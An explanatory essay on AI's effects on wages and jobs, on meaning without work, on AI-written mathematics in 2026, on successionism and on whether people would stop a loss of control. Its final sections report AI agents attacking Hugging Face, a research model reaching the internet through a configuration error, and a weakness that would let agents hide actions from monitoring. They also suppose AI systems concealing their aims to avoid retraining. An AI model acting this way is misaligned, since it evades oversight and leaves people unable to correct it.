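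Customers may also want a person to do the work. Chess computers have been stronger than any human for decades, but people still watch human grandmasters. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to reserve for people, such as those of priests and judges. It finds that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines were able to do everything.

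The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more doubtful. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he asks whether parents would really keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his slides on the paper, he accepts that the value of art and sport comes from watching people perform, but thinks this would bring growing wages only to a select few. That seems right for singers, since one recording can serve millions of listeners. But if people also preferred humans for childcare and nursing, those jobs would employ far more people, because each carer can look after only a few people at once.

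Laws could also reserve work for people, for example by requiring a human judge or pilot. In the repair example, a minimum wage of $15 an hour would do the opposite, because nobody would hire the person. *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar US manufacturers on either side of state borders, using data from 1992 to 2021. It found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to the average.

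### Restrepo's model

Restrepo studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power. He assumes that computing power grows without limit and that competitive markets pay workers and computer owners what they add to output.

He divides work into two kinds. The supply of bottleneck work must keep growing for the economy to grow without limit; otherwise, the value of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy and food, moving goods and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay at its present level without holding growth back. In the long run AI does all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work stays entirely with people because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

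This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't require AI to make only bread and leave the wine to people. If it did, the supply of bread would grow with the number of computers, while the supply of wine would be limited to what people could produce. Eventually an extra bottle of wine would be worth much more than an extra truckload of bread, and AI would start making wine too. Restrepo points out that Ricardo, the economist who introduced comparative advantage, showed only that at least one of two trading partners specialises. A large enough partner makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. Likewise, in the repair example, if there are more broken appliances than people can mend, the AI does the remaining repairs and its costs cap what people can charge.

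If all work is bottleneck work, the model's long-run results come down to two formulas:

output = A × (Q + H)

labour's share of income = H ÷ (Q + H)

If the economy's total computing power keeps growing while the amount needed to replicate everyone's work stays fixed, labour's share of income falls towards zero. The amount needed is calculated by counting each person at the most demanding task they can do. Wages stay above zero because each worker still frees up some computing power for other uses.

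Restrepo's figures suggest this could take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, citing an estimate from early 2023, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. With the lower brain figure, 8.2 billion people would have about 80,000 times the capacity of all those computers, which would have to double about 16 times to match them. But a computer may be able to do a person's work with less capacity than a brain has. If each AI worker needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Karnofsky assumes, about ten doublings would be enough.

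Autor and Kausik (2026) point out in *Resolving the automation paradox* that workers' pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If that share dropped from 60% to 40% while total income doubled, workers' total pay would rise by a third. Restrepo goes further and argues that AGI can't make workers as a group poorer than they were before it. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much. He acknowledges that this argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and people own these resources too. However, that ownership would give less protection to people who have no land of their own.

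Averages also don't show what happens to particular workers. If computing power is the main constraint, Restrepo expects AI to take over tasks gradually and wages to move smoothly. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, a worker may earn a large premium until someone solves the problem, then lose it at once. Most income would eventually go to the owners of computers, so Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource. AEI, a free-market think tank, suggests that people in a very rich society might choose to work less, though they could do so only if they had a claim on the income from the machines.

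The model depends heavily on the assumption that AI can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour keeps its economic role, even with unlimited computing power, if only people can do at least one essential physical task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies a different bottleneck, the cost of having people verify what AI produces. Checking would support many jobs as long as AI couldn't do it reliably, but a company in a competitive market would be tempted to skip it.

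### Rising wages, then a collapse

Korinek and Suh's model can produce a much sharper fall in wages. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a rising threshold, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a lot of one is little use without the others.

Automation raises wages at first. When machines make most parts of a product plentiful, the parts that still need a person become more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, the same number of workers crowd into the few that remain. Labour stops being scarcer than machines when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches:

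(K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L)

Once machines can do a large enough share of tasks, people have to take some tasks that machines can also do, and they earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. If the amount of machinery and other capital equals the amount of labour, that threshold is half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it is 91%. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital grows relative to automation, because building more machines makes labour scarcer and automating more tasks makes it less scarce.

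Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise indefinitely, and output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
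| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's parameter values, the wage falls by about 64%, from about 1.40 units to 0.50. In the two AGI scenarios it then stays there, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. These figures illustrate how the model works, since nobody knows how many tasks lie in the tail.

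This doesn't contradict Restrepo's claim that workers as a group don't lose, because he compares the AGI economy with a different starting point, an economy with no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation also equals the wage with no automation. Workers lose the gains they made during the long period when machines made labour scarce, and those gains make up most of what people now think of as a normal wage.

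Scarce natural resources make the outlook for workers worse. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to their model, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of all income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

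### When machines shrink their own market

Korinek and Suh's baseline model has a single household that owns everything and plans for the indefinite future. If its wages collapse, it still receives the income from the machines and can invest it. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues instead model people who work and save when young and live on their savings when old.

The trouble is that old code keeps running and competes with people writing new code today. The older generation gains from cheaper production, but the young earn less and save less. Their savings would have paid for the next generation's machines and buildings, so capital becomes scarce and output eventually falls. Under some conditions everyone ends up worse off in the long run, because people can no longer afford as much of what the machines produce.

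Everyone in this economy may still have a job, but with low pay. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff stresses the harm to future generations, which he thinks models with a single household miss. Well-designed redistribution could prevent the decline, for example by taxing older people who gain and giving the money to the young. Benzell and colleagues warn that cruder measures, such as restricting how much people work, could make things worse. The decline depends on owners spending much of their gains. If they invested that money instead, capital would be less scarce.

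*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimates the effects of three possible paths up to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and barely affects unemployment. The State of AI reports that on the extreme path the economy ends up 32.4% larger than it would be without AI, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%. If the economy without AI is 100, workers' income is 60, compared with 59.8 (45.2% of 132.4) on the extreme path, so the whole gain goes to owners of capital.

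### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign that AI is already reducing demand for some workers comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as customer service, with occupations less exposed to AI. It uses data on millions of workers up to June 2026 from ADP, which handles pay for roughly one in six American workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in the less exposed ones. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

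The 19% gap is measured relative to young people's employment in less exposed jobs, so part of it can come from growth in those jobs. If employment there had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89, an actual loss of 11%.

Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune lists higher interest rates, excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic and distortions from remote work. The economist Torsten Slok blames a labour market in which firms hire and fire few people, which is hardest on those looking for their first job. Remote work is a plausible explanation because many computer jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, where beginners have less chance to learn from colleagues.

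Brynjolfsson and colleagues have answered some of this. In the first version of their paper, the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and occupations suited to remote work. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note, they accept that interest rates affect overall employment but find them a poor explanation for the unusually large fall in entry-level hiring.

The timing of the decline and the makeup of the groups still make it hard to tell whether AI is the cause. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, notes that other studies in the United States and the United Kingdom also find less hiring of young people in exposed jobs, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline. Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* reports that the gap shrinks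 when the researchers allow for differences in education, and that they don't claim to have proved AI is the cause. The gap has widened steadily since 2022. This is harder to attribute to pandemic hiring, which ended years ago, but it could still have more than one cause.

Unemployment among recent US graduates hasn't spiked. It stayed at roughly 5 to 6% during 2025, according to the New York Fed. That was higher than the rate for all workers, but the gap appeared before ChatGPT came out.

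### How close is this to redundancy?

Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would affect only a small part of the workforce. Suppose four million young Americans would otherwise have worked in exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall would be 760,000 jobs, or about 0.5% of the 164 million people employed in December 2025, according to American Action Forum. Around five million Americans leave or lose a job every month, most of them to take another, so a shortfall this size could easily go unnoticed in the national totals. Some of the missing young workers may also have found jobs in other occupations.

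Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job displacement across the economy. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026) reports that US employment has grown by about 6% since late 2022, including in the occupations most exposed to AI. If companies were producing as much as before with far fewer people, productivity should be rising quickly. But a Federal Reserve measure of productivity that excludes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, according to Luck's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

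Many people already use AI at work, but this is weak evidence that it can replace them, because a firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails counts as an adopter just like one that has automated its call centre. GPA puts the share of US workers who use AI at work at nearly half. In mid-2025, fewer than one in ten firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The share was about 18% later that year, when the bureau asked about use in any business function. The share of workers can be much higher than the share of firms because large firms employ many more people than small ones, and some employees use AI without any company plan.

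The lack of damage so far is weaker evidence about the future than it appears. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. Anyone watching only pay would see good news until shortly before the collapse. It would be more worrying if experienced people in exposed jobs began to lose work and couldn't find anything comparable elsewhere. Payroll data up to June 2026 show no sign that they are losing work.

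## What would people lose if machines did everything better?

Suppose machines do every task better than people can, and everyone has a home, good food and medical care, whether or not they have a job. A village doctor in this world could still lose four things. Her patients wouldn't need her, and she could no longer take credit for curing them. Her skill and her understanding of disease would fade without practice, and she might have no say in how the village looked after its sick.

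People can lose one of these and keep the others. A retired doctor has no patients, but she has still saved lives. A chess champion achieves something that nobody needs. A patient can understand her illness without being able to treat it, and a voter can help decide hospital funding without understanding medicine.

### Being needed

In 1933, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the classic study of people whose work nobody wants. They studied Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory had closed in 1929 and 1930. In about three-quarters of the families, nobody had a job. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library as before, even though it had stopped charging a fee. A researcher with a hidden watch found that men walked down the main street more slowly than women and stopped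 more often. The women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had households to run.

Poverty explains some of this. The families that coped best had 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while the most apathetic had 19. The villagers had also lost status, and none of them had chosen to stop working. A comfortable world without work might have none of these problems, so Marienthal alone is a poor guide to it.

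Later studies separate some of these causes. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to paid survey work, roughly the same money without work, or a control group. Only the paid work improved psychological wellbeing, mostly among men. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. But people in a refugee camp have little else to do, so the result may not apply to people with gardens, clubs and money for travel.

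Status matters even when nothing else changes. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) followed unemployed Germans into retirement and found that their life satisfaction rose once they were no longer expected to work, although they still had no job. Choice seems to matter as well. Swedes who won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, and winners generally cut back their work only a little.

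People may need only a little work to get its mental health benefits. Using data on about 71,000 people in the UK, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that moving from unemployment into a job of up to eight hours a week was associated with a 30% lower risk of mental health problems, on average. Longer hours brought no clear further gain. If that is right, five people could share a 40-hour job and each get most of the mental health benefit. However, people whose health is improving may also find it easier to get a job, which would make work seem more beneficial than it is.

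Bostrom thinks free time could lose its point too. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take people's jobs, from deep redundancy, in which they also remove the practical reasons for most other effort. Someone who gives up work might plan to exercise, decorate the house and spend more time bringing up the children. But a pill might provide the same fitness, an AI might choose furniture the owner likes better, and a robot might be the better parent.

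Bostrom argues that people would still have a good deal. They could enjoy pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, set themselves goals, and take part in relationships and traditions. A machine can't keep your promise to come in person. A grandmother who wants her grandson to visit won't be satisfied with a robot, even if it is more entertaining than he is.

But that depends on the grandmother. If she comes to prefer the robot, her grandson loses the one role that seemed safe, and no law could make her miss him. Bostrom's argument is convincing if people keep valuing one another for who they are, but less convincing if they mainly value good company.

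### Achievement without necessity

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that in a utopia where nobody lacked anything, games would be what was left worth doing. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule that makes the job harder because she wants to do it that way. Even if computers had already answered all of a scientist's questions, he could refuse to look up the answers, as people do with crosswords.

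Suits also supplied the best objection. Near the end of the book, his Grasshopper imagines people who discover that they have only been playing games and decide that their lives aren't worth living. Curing malaria and finishing a hard crossword may take equal skill, but only curing malaria saves children's lives. Games can preserve difficulty and pride in doing something well, but not the difference that the result makes to someone else.

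John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, accepts this loss in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most paid work is bad for people and that they should be glad to lose it. He worries more about automation outside work, because it cuts the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. People could merge with machines to keep up, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits with limited stakes, not necessarily inside a computer. But people absorbed in their games would be leaving someone or something else to run the power stations and decide where to build the next city.

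Machines have already surpassed people at chess and Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and 25 years later the website Chess.com had 100 million registered members. The number of accounts overstates the number of regular players, but many people clearly still play chess. The adjustment was more painful for Go players. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

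Other Go professionals kept playing and got better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong AI to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their play had hardly changed for decades, but it improved markedly after AI surpassed them. They also played more new moves, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years. Some of this was imitation of the machines, but the players weren't only repeating memorised openings.

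Games have two advantages that most work lacks. Nobody needed the result of a chess match, so better machines didn't make matches pointless, and organisers can ban computers from matches. A hospital that banned a better diagnostic system to protect its doctors' sense of achievement would harm its patients.

### Skills that fade

Doctors may lose skill even while they are still in charge. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

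The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study didn't assign patients at random, and doctors may have used the AI on different kinds of patients after it arrived. The study therefore gives reason to worry about skill loss but doesn't reliably measure it.

People who use AI may also never learn a skill in the first place. At Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and let a randomly chosen half use AI. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, though this may be because they were keener to learn.

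When people lose a skill because machines do it better, others have a reason to care if the machines sometimes fail, or if people want to be able to check what the machines tell them. If a machine is always available and always right, a doctor's declining diagnostic skill is a loss mainly to the doctor. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars, and few people feel poorer for it.

### Mathematics in 2026

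Mathematicians began to face all of these losses at once in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, replied with a declaration. Terence Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

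The medallists argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem is useful because people have to develop new ideas to solve it, and other mathematicians then spend years simplifying those ideas until students can learn them. If a machine supplies only the solution, that work may never happen. One signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared getting a solution this way to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

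OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One result was a step towards the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

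OpenAI's papers were much less impressive to read, and the company soon retracted or amended several. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin".

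The gap between what has been proved and what people understand widened on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

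Alpöge published no version of the proof for people to read. He says a written draft would run to about 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading that at ten pages a day would take more than 16 years. Alpöge contributed a central idea, but he says he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians therefore have excellent evidence that the hypothesis is true but so far don't understand well why it is.

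Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a landmark of twentieth-century algebra, runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. But people wrote those pages, so at least one person must have followed each part of the argument, whereas a machine's proof could contain pages that nobody has ever followed.

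Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, refused to sign the declaration for a different reason. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he agrees that mathematics is in crisis but objects to treating understanding as the only proper goal. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, want above all to solve problems. They stand to lose the achievement of solving them, and a clearly written machine proof would be little consolation.

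Gowers also describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers and understood the subject better when he met it again in class. A child could still do this in a world where computers had every answer, much as Suits expected. It is less clear who would pay adults to do it.

### Young mathematicians

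*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) gives a hopeful answer, predicting that mathematicians will spend less effort on being first to a result and more on judging, explaining and connecting what AI produces. But if machines did everything better, mathematicians would no longer be needed for that work, just as they would no longer be needed to prove theorems.

Many young mathematicians are already having doubts about an academic career. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. It found that 69.9% thought their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Only about 9% thought their chances had risen, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. One respondent found it hard to do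 research when it felt as if "none of the individual work will matter much in the future". Another didn't enjoy the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might prefer to leave.

The informal survey spread by email and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts. Many also feared for their funding and careers, so the 69.9% reflects both a loss of meaning and ordinary worry about getting a job, much as people in Marienthal were both idle and hungry.

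### A say in the common future

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose roughly 750 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted wanted AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on their internal models. The advisory group warned of a two-tier system in which companies get ahead of everyone else and shut mathematicians out of their own subject.

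The prospect may also make researchers more secretive. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Tao says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives people a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. In this case, though, mathematicians lost influence to OpenAI, a company run by people. Its managers could have decided otherwise, and a government could have forced them to.

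In a fully automated world, people might live comfortably but have little influence over how it is run. Today, 50 million voters can together remove a government that has misjudged what they want, even though each voter has almost no effect on the election. If people lost that collective power, as gradual disempowerment would imply, they would have to hope that the machines never made a serious mistake about them. Danaher's virtual utopia offers no protection against such a mistake, which seems a stronger objection to it than any doubt about whether games are worthwhile.

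### Should people bow out?

Some people think humanity should accept or even welcome this loss. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version in *Mind Children* (1988), where he foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robot* (1999) he described future machines as humanity's children, "ourselves in more potent form", and thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

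Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, took up Moravec's argument in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". He said that people should not resist succession but prepare for it, and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can make humanity act as one.
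2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last of these claims is the second-species argument again, and it has the same gap, since AI could be able to take control without doing so. Even if all four claims are true, they show only that succession will happen, and it could still be bad. Sutton's case for welcoming it rests on a separate idea, that people can choose to see AI as their offspring and take pride in it.

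In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts an argument he heard at a party between the Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution", and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring carbon-based life over silicon. Page himself has published no full statement of his view.

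There is a serious argument that if people matter because they think, feel and love, a being that did these things more deeply would matter at least as much, whatever it was made of. People already accept that their grandchildren will replace them and live differently. Machines might also survive in places and times where human bodies couldn't.

The argument fails if the machines feel nothing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a future of astonishing technology with nobody there to enjoy it as a "Disneyland without children". Moravec expected his robots to be conscious, but there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. People could wait until they understand consciousness better before giving up their place, and they couldn't undo a mistake. This weakens a possible successionist reply that even a small chance of trillions of happy digital minds is worth the risk.

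Nobody has consented to being replaced by machines. Successionists can point out that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, and that no generation gets a veto over the next. Moravec compares the machines to our children, but children don't normally replace their parents by force, and most parents help shape what their children become. His comparison fits a succession in which people chose to have fewer children over several centuries much better than one in which machines took people's land next year.

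The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the demand for a neutral justification for favoring humans. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without people. He thought that someone who weighed their case impartially would have missed the point, and that the appropriate question was "Which side are you on?" Similarly, a mother saves her own child from a fire because the child is hers, without calculating whether it is the most valuable child in the building.

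One objection is that racists have also appealed to loyalty to their own kind. Williams answered that racists usually feel obliged to invent false reasons why other people matter less, while "she's a human being" works as a reason without any such theory. His answer doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because loyalty to people can't justify cruelty to an AI that suffers. But a person can think that conscious machines deserve to be treated well and still see no reason to give them control of the Earth.

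## Would people notice and stop it in time?

To keep control of the Earth, people would have to notice that they were losing it and act while they still could. Optimists expect them to manage both. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, they point out that the disasters people feared from nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug mostly never came, because people, companies and governments fixed problems as they appeared. Applied to AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

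1. AI systems will be able to do some harm well before any of them could take over.
2. Some of them will do harm, and people will see it.
3. The damage will be bad enough to make people fix the fault or slow development, but not so bad that they can't.
4. AI will still need people to build and run things in the physical world, so people will be able to stop it.

Repeated attempts would make detection more likely. If people had a one-in-ten chance of catching each attempt, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). But this assumes that the systems keep trying whatever the odds, and a system that could judge its chances might wait and try only once.

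Y2K is a poor guide because engineers knew exactly what was wrong and when it would matter. Stuart Russell suspects that governments won't act on AI until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", according to Prothom Alo. Chernobyl did change policy. Italians voted against nuclear power the following year, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. But there had been an earlier warning in 1975, when a reactor of the same type near Leningrad partly melted down. The Soviet authorities never told Chernobyl's operators what had gone wrong.

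Pessimists think people may see a warning and carry on anyway, because a company that stops can lose its customers and investors to one that doesn't. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. According to Prothom Alo, the company's reason was that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and the industry would be less safe. That may be true, but every company can make the same argument, and none will stop if they all follow it.

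Capable systems may also hide their aims. A system that expected people to retrain it for seeking power would do better to behave well until they no longer could do so. There is little sign of this yet, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but hiding might not be difficult. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this.

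If people lose control gradually, there may be no failure for them to notice. David Krueger, who heads the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, thinks it is too dangerous to wait for more warning signs and that people should stop AI now.

### The pauses

The July attack was close to the kind of warning optimists expect, since it did limited damage and alarmed people who could act on it. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to link it to its own agents. The company has since reviewed its models' activity more widely and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so people discovered much of the misbehaviour only afterwards.

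Also in July, more than 1,000 technology employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. OpenAI nevertheless paused by itself the next month and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

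| Company | Length of pause | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks in August | Training of its latest models | Training resumed under tighter controls |
| OpenAI | 11 days, ending 1 October | Training of its most capable models | Training resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | The first stage of training its next flagship model | Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay |

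These pauses are short given the pace of progress. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, a complete six-week halt would reduce that length by only about a fifth compared with no halt. Anthropic's halt is partial, and OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total.

The companies did use the time to improve their security. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed previously unknown flaws they found. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's delay, which makes the delay better evidence for the optimists than either of OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, so it could afford to wait.

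But each company decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think the companies' strongest internal models have become too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether. They have no formal power to make that happen.

### From Amodei's plan to the White House accord

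Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed a slowdown in three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to check safety practices and report incidents independently. Next, the companies would coordinate to limit how fast they improve their models. Finally, governments would cooperate on worldwide limits. Anthropic committed to the first step, which Franzen notes did not slow its own training. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours.

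Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They say antitrust law allows each company to slow down for safety on its own but forbids rivals to agree to do so, because customers would get less for their money. Amodei had foreseen this legal obstacle and asked the government to mediate talks between companies about slowing down, or at least enable them. If the plaintiffs are right, companies can't solve the problem of competition by themselves.

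On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but is voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

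The accord now has some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same day. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the controls should prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which happened in July. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord isn't legally binding.

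### What the law can do

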